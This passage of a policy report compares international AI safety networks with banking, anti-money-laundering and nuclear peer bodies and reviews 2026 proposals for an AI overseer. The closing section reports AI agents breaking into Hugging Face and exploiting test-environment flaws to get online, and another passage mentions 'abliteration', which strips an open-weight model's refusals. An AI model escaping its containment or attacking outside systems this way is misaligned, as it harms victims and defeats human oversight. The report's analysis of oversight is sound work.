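| Local-language tests | 1,000 translations and 1,800 readings of replies | Only where members share a language |
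| Computing | Less than $100 online, perhaps $1,000 on rented chips | Yes |
| Access to the model | An ordinary customer account | The institute can buy this itself |
| Training data and the developer's own test records | Useful for explaining failures | No, unless the developer agrees |
| Monitoring after launch | Local staff who can see real conversations | No |

The regional GPU pools would do little for this test. They would be more useful if the ministry wanted to run an open-weight model on its own machines so that patients' data stayed in the country, or if the institute tested agents, which can use hundreds of times as much computing. For simple chatbots, money for translators would achieve more. Translating the same 500 questions into 25 African languages would take about 3,100 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work. Any country with speakers of one of those languages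 could then use the translations.

Even with a network's help, a small test can also miss rare dangerous mistakes. If the reviewers find none in 300 replies in one language, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of checks. At that rate, a service that answered 10,000 questions a month in that language might give 100 dangerous replies a month. The ministry would have to keep checking real conversations after launch and repeat the test whenever the company changed the model. The repeats would be cheaper because the translations would already exist.

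The example also shows that an institute can do useful work with an ordinary customer's access, because the ministry cares about the version its patients will use, with the safeguards on. The ministry can also refuse to buy, which gives it power over the supplier without a new law. According to Berliner Zeitung, Mottley said in Bridgetown that her government's ability to switch off what it buys must be "a condition of purchase". A government can put that in a contract if it has someone who can check that the switch works.

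She also wants an AI company to pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. A purchase contract can't achieve this, because the bank and the government might not be customers of that company. Barbados would need a law and a way to enforce it against a foreign company.

### Does capacity lead to oversight?

Supporters of capacity building often treat it as the first step towards regulation, because a government must be able to measure what it regulates. The UN panel writes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. For example, a ministry without its own test would have to trust the supplier's scores, which might be based entirely on tests in English.

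Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared the problem to aviation at a conference in New Delhi. She said that authorities set the safe distance between aircraft at a runway only after extensive research and simulation. She accepted that small states can't dictate the rules for systems from elsewhere, but thought they could still turn scientific findings into policy.

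Britain's experience is some evidence that skill can bring access, since companies let its expert institute test unreleased models. But Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, apparently at the White House's request, even though its evaluators were as skilled as before. A small African institute with equally good staff would presumably have less influence in Washington than Britain does.

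Countries can also acquire legal power before they have the skill to use it. EU ministers approved the AI Act in May 2024, more than a year before the AI Office helped to run the Network's third joint test. Britain has had the skill for longer but still has no legal right to access an unreleased model. Skill therefore seems to make legal power more useful without creating it. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in New Delhi that standards have no practical effect unless a country has an agency that can enforce them. Mottley said that only governments willing to legislate could limit the concentration of power, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

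Training could even make governments less willing to challenge developers if the developers provide it. At the same conference, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank recommended that poorer countries practise defending themselves in staged attacks with large technology companies. The companies know the most about their own systems, so this is probably the fastest way to learn. But officials who learn from one company may adopt its tools and its idea of what counts as dangerous, and they may avoid challenging the company so that it keeps inviting them.

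The best evidence for this fear is indirect. METR's unpaid reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in admitted that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected some of their drafting. If experienced evaluators feel that pressure, newly trained officials may well feel it more. A better test would compare how often officials trained by developers and officials trained by universities advised against a purchase.

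Dependence on a supplier's technology is easier to show. When Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026 after an American directive, any foreign institute that used one of them as its automated grader would have had to stop work. Segun and colleagues worry about similar dependence in African computing, where Huawei plans to invest $430 million in data centres. A regional GPU pool would do little to reduce that dependence if one foreign company owned the chips and could switch them off.

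Institutes can reduce this risk by using several suppliers and keeping an open-weight model on their own machines. The UN panel notes that a developer can't revoke access to such a model, but warns that users can remove its safeguards.

Small countries could also buy AI systems together. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept a set of safety principles to get access to markets, dpa-AFX reported. Barbados alone is too small a customer to demand much. If fifteen Caribbean governments bought their chatbots jointly, they could demand an off switch, test results in the local creoles and notice of every change to the model, and one shared institute could check all three. They would still have no say over models they did not buy, including any that attacked their banks.

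## Non-binding networks in banking, money laundering and nuclear power

A bank failure or a reactor accident can harm countries that had no say over the bank or reactor. The international bodies that work on such risks often have no more legal power than the Network. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes rules for banks, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews how countries fight money laundering, and associations of nuclear operators send engineers to inspect each other's plants. Ho and colleagues listed FATF, along with the UN's aviation and nuclear agencies, as a precedent for a body that would govern advanced AI.

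### Basel: members write the rules into their own law

Central banks from a group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after a German bank, Herstatt, collapsed and left banks abroad unpaid. According to the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force, and members reach them by consensus. Members commit to put its standards into domestic law by an agreed date and to let other members review the result.

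The best-known standard is a ratio. A bank multiplies each asset $A_i$ by a weight $w_i$ that reflects its risk. Its capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, has to be at least 8 per cent of the total, before various extra buffers:

$$\frac{\text{capital}}{\sum_i w_i A_i}\ \ge\ 0.08.$$

A loan of €100 million with a weight of 50 per cent counts as €50 million, so it requires €4 million of capital. Capital is expensive, so a government that demands less of it than its neighbours lets its banks lend more cheaply. Without a common rule, governments would face a race dilemma.

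The Committee publishes a draft standard and normally takes comments for 90 days. Once the members agree on a text and a date, each adopts the rule through its own legislature or regulator, and may make it stricter. The national supervisor then enforces the rule, and can examine a bank's books, stop it from paying dividends and, as a last resort, close it.

Many large banks calculate the weights with their own models, so two banks with identical loans can report different ratios. The Committee tries to separate variation caused by real differences in risk from variation caused by differences in practice, much as the Network's pilot teams did with their arithmetic scores. The newest rules also set a floor for the total from a bank's own models, at 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard method.

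The Basel Committee publishes a colour-coded table showing which members have adopted each standard. Reviewers also compare each member's rules with the international text and grade them compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* graded the country largely compliant in 2014, which means that it had missed only minor provisions.

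The EU did worse that year. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* found eight of the 14 parts of its capital rules compliant and four largely compliant. It graded the part on banks' own models for credit risk as materially non-compliant and gave the EU the same grade overall. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* pointed out that this was the worst overall grade of any jurisdiction reviewed by then.

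The Committee could not fine the EU for this. Publicity does seem to have some effect. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that members had dealt with most of the 98 flaws that reviewers found in national rules, though some were slow. But flaws that nobody profits from are the easiest to repair, so a high repair rate doesn't show that reviews can overcome a strong lobby.

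### How late countries delayed the others

The last parts of Basel III, the reforms that followed the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, were due on 1 January 2023. By the end of September 2025, the new rules on credit risk were in force in around 80 per cent of the 27 member jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee. The rules on market risk, which cover losses from trading, were in force in nearly 40 per cent. More than 40 per cent of members had brought final standards into force only in the preceding year.

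The United States was among the late members. American regulators' 2023 proposal would have raised large banks' capital requirements by up to 20 per cent. The banks lobbied hard against it, and the March 2026 version would lower the requirements for the big Wall Street banks by about 5 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). The regulators wrote in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) that capital would stay substantially higher than before the crisis. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress in December 2026 that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

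A document published by the Council of the EU criticises the American proposal for giving no clear start date and departing from the international standard on market risk. It also notes that Britain planned to apply the simpler version of that standard in 2027 and the rules for banks' own models in 2028.

The EU put all the standards except the market-risk rules into force in January 2025. It had already postponed those rules by two years, the longest delay its law allowed, when the European Commission adopted a multiplier in June 2026 to offset their effect on the capital of the banks they hit hardest. The multiplier would apply for three years from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. The Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* states openly that it did this because other major jurisdictions were late and European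 banks had to be able to compete with theirs.

All these regulators had the legal power to bind their own banks, but they still hesitated to go first, so domestic enforcement had only moved the race dilemma from companies to governments. About four-fifths of members still adopted the credit-risk rules without a treaty, though up to three years late, even though the rules cost their banks money.

### FATF: reviews, a list and other people's banks

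The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its 40 recommendations include requiring banks to identify their customers. Over 200 countries and territories have committed to follow them, most through regional partner bodies, even though the recommendations are not a treaty.

The listing procedure begins with a review. Assessors from other countries read the country's laws, visit for about two weeks, and rate the country on each recommendation. They also rate it on 11 outcomes, such as whether the police actually confiscate criminal money. FATF's members discuss the assessors' report, and FATF publishes it.

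A country with poor results then goes to a special review group. In the round of reviews that began in 2014, one way to get there was to receive either of the two lowest ratings on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations. The country normally gets a year to improve. If it hasn't done enough by then, FATF agrees an action plan with its government and puts it on a public "grey list". FATF updates the list three times a year and removes a country once a visiting team confirms that it has carried out the plan. In 2024 FATF decided to concentrate on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and to give the poorest more time.

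The worst cases go on a separate "black list", which has included Iran and North Korea for years. FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to business with these countries and sometimes to take countermeasures.

Grey-listing hurts a country mainly through foreign banks. The EU puts most grey-listed countries on its own list, which legally obliges European banks to make extra checks. Suppose a Frankfurt bank earns €50,000 a year handling payments for a small bank in a listed country. If the extra checks cost €60,000, the Frankfurt bank will probably close the account. It also risks a fine from its own regulator if it misses criminal money. FATF therefore needs no power over the listed country, because foreign banks already answer to their own regulators.

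### What listing does to capital flows

Economists disagree about how large this cost is. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by Kida and Paetzold (2021) of the International Monetary Fund, covers 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. It estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

FATF tends to list countries that investors have other reasons to avoid, which makes the effect of listing hard to isolate. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to pick, from many country characteristics, those that best predict capital flows or listing, then estimated the effect of listing with those characteristics held constant. This method can't correct for unmeasured factors. If a corruption scandal both frightened investors and led to the listing, the estimated effect of listing would include some of the scandal's effect.

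Other studies found less. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages. It found that the number of payments listed countries received fell by up to 10 per cent, while the number they sent did not change. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general effect on international bank flows. These studies measure different things over different periods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that 7.6 per cent is a high estimate and that the size of the effect isn't settled.

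Governments may respond to the list even if its true cost is modest, because ministers don't know the cost either. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier, but that countries were much worse at using them. A government can pass a law in a few months to get off a list, but it needs years to build competent financial police.

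### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every operator of a commercial plant in the country joined.

About every two years, INPO staff and engineers from other companies spend roughly two weeks at a plant. They watch people at work, question managers and give the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. INPO sends the report to the company's chief executive and does not publish it. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO's president told chief executives at a private yearly meeting how their plants compared. This humiliated executives whose plants compared badly in front of the people whose opinions they cared about most.

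The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Under American law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total across some 95 reactors. Each operator therefore has a direct financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

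INPO has a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants and can shut them. NRC staff can read INPO's reports, and the NRC relies on INPO to accredit training programmes. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure was much more effective once a shutdown was costing the company money every day. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with too little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's directors, and the president resigned and the chairman retired early.

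American plants have run far more reliably since 1979, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, to organise similar reviews worldwide. No worldwide regulator backs WANO, and national regulators vary. The Japanese company Tepco belonged to WANO when a tsunami flooded its Fukushima plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. Tepco's own calculations in 2008 had suggested that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but the plant's defences were designed for one of less than six.

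WANO's reviews at the time dealt mainly with daily operation, so they were unlikely to catch this even at a cooperative plant. A Japanese parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that collusion between Tepco, the regulators and the government had caused the disaster. WANO then began reviewing plants every four years instead of every six, and added emergency planning and some aspects of design to its reviews.

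The disaster also showed that operators had been right to fear each other's accidents. Germany closed eight reactors within months and decided to abandon nuclear power, and Japan ran almost no reactors for several years. But this fear had not led Tepco's peers to examine the danger that caused the disaster, perhaps because engineers from the same industry shared the same assumptions.

### Where frontier AI is different

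| | Basel Committee | FATF | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Reviewers on behalf of the members | Assessors from other countries | INPO staff and engineers from other operators |
| What is published | Adoption dates, reports and grades | Reports, ratings and two lists | Nothing about individual plants |
| Who imposes the cost | National supervisors, on banks; nobody, on states | Foreign banks and investors | Other executives, the insurer and the NRC |

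The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. Six companies signed the White House accord, far fewer than INPO had to bring together in 1979, and they could inspect each other's test records every few months. But a single refusal leaves a large part of the industry outside the network.

The Network would find it harder than the Basel Committee to turn its agreements into law. Basel's members include supervisors, who already have the power to inspect banks. Most of the Network's institutes have no such power over developers, so they would first have to persuade a parliament or ministry to require any test they agreed on. Governments might then delay the rule and cite each other's delays, as the EU did with market risk rules.

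AI also lacks a measure comparable to the capital ratio. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. It cites a researcher named Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

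Computing power is easier to count, and most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate models trained with more than a certain number of operations. But the proposed international limits run from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model trained two years from now with $10^{24}$ operations could match one that just exceeds a limit of $10^{25}$ today, yet escape regulation. A Basel rule adopted three years late still applies to much the same kinds of loans, but an AI rule delayed that long might apply to models no longer in use.

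Compliance is also harder to observe with AI. A bank keeps audited accounts, and a reactor stays in one place for decades, so visiting engineers can watch its staff. AI developers can change a model or its safeguards between inspections. An inspector with access to complete test records could still learn a lot, as METR's reviewers did at OpenAI, so the problem is partly a lack of access.

FATF relies on the threat of exclusion, which would be difficult to reproduce for AI. The Frankfurt bank loses little when it drops a customer in a small listed economy, but a company that gave up the best available AI model might lose business to competitors that kept it. FATF has also never listed the United States or China, whose developers an AI list would most need to cover. A list could work better against a second-rank developer whose customers had good alternatives. Insurers might also refuse to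 cover hospitals or banks that used agents from a listed company, which would create financial pressure without a treaty.

INPO's example appeals most to companies that dislike regulation, but it is the hardest to apply to AI. American nuclear companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and an accident at one may even help its rivals, as might have happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's directive took only Anthropic's models offline. INPO did survive when some American electricity markets later opened to competition, so monopoly may not be essential once companies are used to sharing. But the nuclear operators also shared an insurer, a regulator that could close any of their plants, and a liability fund of a kind that frontier developers don't have.

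A disaster bad enough to shut down the whole industry would give AI developers the shared fear that nuclear operators have. They could try to act before one happens, for example by setting up a mutual insurer that required inspections. But a developer that thought itself safer than the others, or expected governments to exempt it from a shutdown, would have little reason to join.

### Turning a voluntary standard into a duty

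Institutes can also influence developers through the organisations that write technical standards. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that the institutes suit this work because they have technical skill, are part of government, and can bring companies and researchers together. The main venue is a joint AI committee of two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where each national delegation has one vote.

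Suppose the Network's members want developers to keep full records of their safety tests. Several institutes persuade their countries' standards bodies to propose this to the joint committee. Experts draft a text, the delegations approve it, and it becomes a voluntary standard, which developers can still ignore. Then a legislature passes a law that either requires developers to follow the standard or treats those who follow it as complying with a broader duty. The EU uses the second method for many products, and European standards bodies are preparing standards for its AI Act in this way. Under either law, the regulator checks compliance, and a developer that doesn't keep the records risks a penalty unless the law lets it prove in some other way that it meets the duty.

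Contracts can do the same for a single customer. A health ministry that cites the standard in a contract doesn't have to write its own requirement, which is useful for a country with few experts. If the supplier keeps no records, the ministry can stop paying or sue.

The choice of countries affects what a standard can cover. Fort expects a group of like-minded governments, such as those that signed in Seoul, to work fastest and be best able to agree on safety thresholds. Others might see the result as illegitimate, though. Talks that include both the United States and China could suit plans for responding to incidents, which aim for a basic level of trust. The full ISO and IEC membership has the most legitimacy, but it is slow and has less expertise in frontier AI.

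The slow revision of standards is a serious objection to relying on them. Standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can start sooner. Legislators also have to decide which edition to cite. If they name the 2027 edition, developers may have to follow an outdated test in 2031. If they cite whatever edition is current, a committee in which industry has a large role can change the law without a vote in parliament. Institutes could reduce both problems by standardising practices that rarely need to change, such as record-keeping and the reporting of uncertainty, and putting the test questions in guidance they can update every few months.

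ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards, so a small institute or a university might have to pay to read a rule that the law requires developers to follow. The Network publishes its own guidance for free, and its members could keep doing so for whatever they submit. Members would also have to send staff to years of committee meetings, where large companies can afford to send more people.

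## The 2026 proposals for a stronger international network

Several of the 2026 proposals borrow from older regulators. OpenAI cited aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep national authority, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, modeled his proposal on the body that polices American stockbrokers. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA can send inspectors into nuclear plants and report a state to the UN Security Council, so Støre's comparison implies much more power than OpenAI's.

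### The developers' plans

Hassabis published his plan in July, a month after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Developers would fund an American standards body to test frontier models for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and deception, according to the South African news site TechCentral. Independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

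The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within about a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which Hassabis based his proposal, already has some power of this kind. Brokers pay for it, but American law requires most of them to join, so a broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business. In its voluntary first stage, the AI body would have no such power over developers.

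Thirty days would also leave too little time for the expert testing that Britain's institute reserves for the most worrying models. The American government already asks for thirty days under its preview programme.

In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body of this type, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI promised to build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support".

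OpenAI's international proposal followed on 21 September. It would have the United States lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models, through the existing safety institutes and national industry bodies. The company's main concern was recursive self-improvement (RSI), its term for AI systems that take on more of the work of developing their successors. Standards might cover how much of a company's research runs without people, which automated research should trigger an immediate human review, and how to classify incidents. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law, and they would not be licences.

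InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave three reasons for common standards: national rules are fragmented, expertise is unevenly spread, and collective action is difficult when each country moves alone. A network of experts can do a lot to reduce the first two problems. The third is the race dilemma, and voluntary standards don't remove it because any government may ignore them.

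OpenAI's list of institutes differs slightly from the Network's membership. It includes Germany and India, which are not separate members, and omits the EU's AI Office, the member with the clearest power to enforce rules on developers. The omission is consistent with a voluntary proposal, though OpenAI may simply have been listing countries.

Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* reported that OpenAI wants standards that favour no particular country, but also argues that leading now will decide whether the United States shapes the global framework. Other governments will notice the tension. Another difficulty is practical, since the American institute would have a central role but has no permanent director. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, says the institute's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for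 much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos models.

OpenAI had been more ambitious earlier in the year. In May it supported an American-led governance body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum that would act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and give the technology to countries and companies that followed its rules, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The forum could have withheld the technology from those that refused, while the September standards would carry no such penalty unless governments made them law.

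### What governments and scientists asked for

The Finnish and Norwegian leaders' *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* proposes mandatory testing and possibly a new institution. Its signatories also want governments to share reports of serious incidents and to give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The institution would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to the text the Finnish president published.

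Even the seemingly mild power to call a meeting depends on someone knowing that a model has crossed the threshold. If the model is unreleased, only the developer and its chosen testers know. The institution could therefore call meetings reliably only if developers had to let outsiders test their models or report their own test results.

On 13 October, some 400 scientists made a narrower and firmer proposal. They asked for containment standards, an international registry of incidents, and a body to oversee developers' compliance with the standards. Containment means keeping a model inside the environment where its developer trains or tests it.

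The Paris Declaration of 9 November calls for the Network to help make evaluation methods and results more comparable and accessible. Its signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also support rapid alert systems and confidential channels for whistleblowers, but committed only to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing incident reports would help.

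The repository could make broken promises easier to detect. If every tested model had an entry, a missing entry would show that a developer had released a model without a published test. But the signatories did not say who decides which findings are sensitive, so a developer could leave out a damaging result and readers might not know it existed.

| | Hassabis, July | OpenAI, September | Finnish and Norwegian call, September | Paris Declaration, November |
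|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Test models, later approve them for the American market | Set standards for measurement, human oversight and incidents | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Compare evaluations, publish findings, share alerts |
| Access to models | Up to 30 days before release | No compulsory review | Mandatory tests before release, with "sufficient access" | Developers support outside tests "where appropriate" |
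| Who pays | Developers | Presumably the governments behind the institutes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who may join | Industry, government, independent experts and open-source developers sit on the board | Countries around the world, led by the United States | UN member states | Not stated; governments and companies signed |
| If a developer refuses | Nothing at first; later, no release in the United States | Nothing, unless a national law adopts the standard | Not stated | Nothing, unless a national law applies |
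| China | Chinese models would have to pass too, but the plan has no means of compelling their developers | Not excluded | Could join through the UN | Not mentioned |
| Open-weight models | Same rules as for closed ones | Same standards should cover both | No distinction | Developers acknowledge the risk and want to keep the benefits |

The Paris signatories singled out "abliteration", a technique for editing an open-weight model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can attempt this, so safeguards that pass a test before release may be removed soon afterwards. Hassabis would require open-weight models to pass testing before release in the United States. This could stop an American company from publishing a model that fails, but not a Chinese company from putting one on a server elsewhere. The founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, by contrast, argues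 that security comes from broad access and released the company's latest model openly, TechCentral reported.

### Who signed, and who did not

The first list of signatories to the Finnish and Norwegian call had leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A version the Dutch government published the next day listed 21 countries, and Komaitis counted more than 30 by mid-October. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc (2026) wrote *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

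Britain, France and Japan did sign the Paris Declaration seven weeks later. The other governments on the official list at Government.nl are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The most likely reason the three signed is that the declaration is less demanding, since it does not call for mandatory testing or a new institution. France may also have preferred a text negotiated in its own capital.

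The nine companies on the list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The list omits every Chinese developer, as well as Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which had all signed the White House accord. The absence of Google and Meta matters most because both had disclosed break-ins by their agents.

Eight of the Network's ten members, all except South Korea and the United States, appear on the first list of the September call or on the Paris list. Support for doing more is therefore broad inside the Network, but it does not include the United States, the government with the most influence over the leading developers.

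### The case for keeping the network voluntary

Supporters of a voluntary network can point to its speed. The members launched it six months after the Seoul summit and presented their first joint test the same day. A treaty usually takes years to negotiate, and then national parliaments have to ratify it. But even the Network is slow compared with the growth in the capabilities it measures. It took 20 months to get from its pilot to written guidance, and the British institute estimates that the capabilities of frontier models double every four months. At that rate, they would grow 32-fold in 20 months.

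Advocates of legal powers can reply that a treaty isn't the only alternative to voluntary cooperation. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, also thinks a worldwide agreement would take years, but he concludes that governments should enforce existing laws. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the United States to use European legislation and computer-crime laws against developers, threatening them with prison or fines in the billions. The June directive against Anthropic came three days after the launch of Fable 5, faster than any network has acted. The need for speed is therefore a good reason not to wait for a treaty, but it isn't a reason to prefer voluntary cooperation to existing national law.

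Getting the United States to take part is harder for those who want an overseer. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that Trump vowed in September not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. His government has refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies, and it would almost certainly stay out of an institution that could order an American company to delay a model. Without the United States, inspectors would have no right to enter the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI.

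But weaker demands have not always secured American participation. The United States did not sign the Paris Declaration, which has no penalties, and although it belongs to the Network, its institute stopped publishing its safety reports. The administration does not oppose compulsion in principle. The former staffer argued in Hyperdimensional that the administration's voluntary testing programme had in effect become a licensing system with requirements that nobody knew. The United States seems to object to foreign authority over American companies. A network without powers avoids this objection but may gain little from American membership beyond being able to list the United States as a member.

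Another argument for waiting is that measurement is too immature for rules. OpenAI's newest proposal, published by 1 December, is a good test of this argument. The company wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards work before going further. According to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the check at the first limit would concern how well people can monitor the model, but OpenAI left open where that limit should be and how a developer would pass the check.

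One measure OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the $i$-th token in a text of $N$ tokens a probability of $p_i$, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to dispute when everyone uses the same text. But two models may divide the text into different tokens, so their scores can't be compared without a correction. A developer can also make a finished model more dangerous without lowering its perplexity, by teaching it to use hacking tools. OpenAI accepts that a limit would also need other tests.

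Immature measurements are a reason against setting numerical limits, but not against requiring developers to keep records, admit evaluators or report incidents. They also weaken the case for the most permissive approach, because developers already rely on them to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Komaitis resists a central overseer for a different reason. He wants expertise spread across many institutions, because an evaluator in Nairobi may notice risks that one in Silicon Valley misses. He cites the response to the Morris worm, a program that disrupted much of the internet in 1988. The United States set up a coordination centre, but it never became a world authority on computer security. Teams multiplied in different countries and industries, and since 1990 a forum called FIRST has helped them share what they learn. For AI, he would add agreed routes to controlled access, and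 accreditation so that an institute could prove it could handle a frontier model securely.

The comparison works well for skills and less well for access. A university infected by the worm could study its own machines, but in 2026 the most important records of the break-ins were on the developers' servers, and most of the victims had noticed nothing. Teams in fifty countries could not have investigated without the developers' help. But Komaitis, who supports mandatory testing, is arguing for many inspectors instead of one. A government can accept that argument and still want the inspectors to have legal powers.

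### The case for an overseer with powers

People who want an overseer often cite developers' conflicts of interest. A developer gains from an early release, and under voluntary arrangements it decides who tests the model, for how long and which records they can see. The body Hassabis proposed would reduce this conflict by giving independent experts a majority on the board, but the companies whose models it tests would fund it.

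Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that six developers each pay $10 million a year towards a budget of $60 million. If one leaves after an unfavourable report, the body loses a sixth of its income and has to dismiss staff. Its managers would know this before they wrote the report. A compulsory levy would remove this threat while still making the industry pay, as many regulators do. The body would therefore be most vulnerable to pressure during the first, voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan.

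Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, doubts that stage would work. He argued in TechCentral that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard", and that FATF and the Basel Committee succeeded because refusal had real consequences. This is right about FATF but only partly right about Basel, whose members can't punish each other for delays.

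Supporters of self-regulation can answer that governments have conflicts of interest too. The American government wants its companies to beat China's, and it has used its control over American companies' models to decide which foreigners may see them. A body answerable to the American government might pass a model because the country needs it. An international institution would dilute that interest, but each member would still have its own. Independent funding and a duty to publish would help limit the influence of both companies and governments.

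Advocates of legal powers also point to absent signatories. Google can stay out of the Paris Declaration and lose at most some goodwill, while a law would apply to it whether it signed or not. But an international overseer would have the same problem, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. If Finland, Norway and the other signatories created an institution without the United States and China, it would have legal authority over some good developers, such as Mistral if France joined, but not over those at the frontier.

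The members could still set conditions for selling models in their own markets. That would give them real power, but the power would come from their national laws and would not require a new institution. The absence of Google and Meta from the Paris list is therefore a better argument for laws in large markets than for an international body.

### What the break-ins prove

The 2026 break-ins are the most concrete evidence that oversight is needed. OpenAI missed several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An overseer with the right to see incident records might have stopped the tests after the first warnings.

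Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who has long been sceptical of warnings about it, thinks the incidents were engineering failures. On this view, companies built insecure test environments and gave agents poor instructions, and the remedy is better engineering. The incidents would then be weak evidence about whether future AI will escape human control, and a poor reason to create an institution like the IAEA.

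The facts partly support him, since a misconfigured test environment or a vague instruction can cause problems without an AI rebelling. Still, some agents exploited flaws to get online. Engineers can fix those flaws, but they have to find them before a more capable agent does, so engineering that is adequate one year may not be enough the next.

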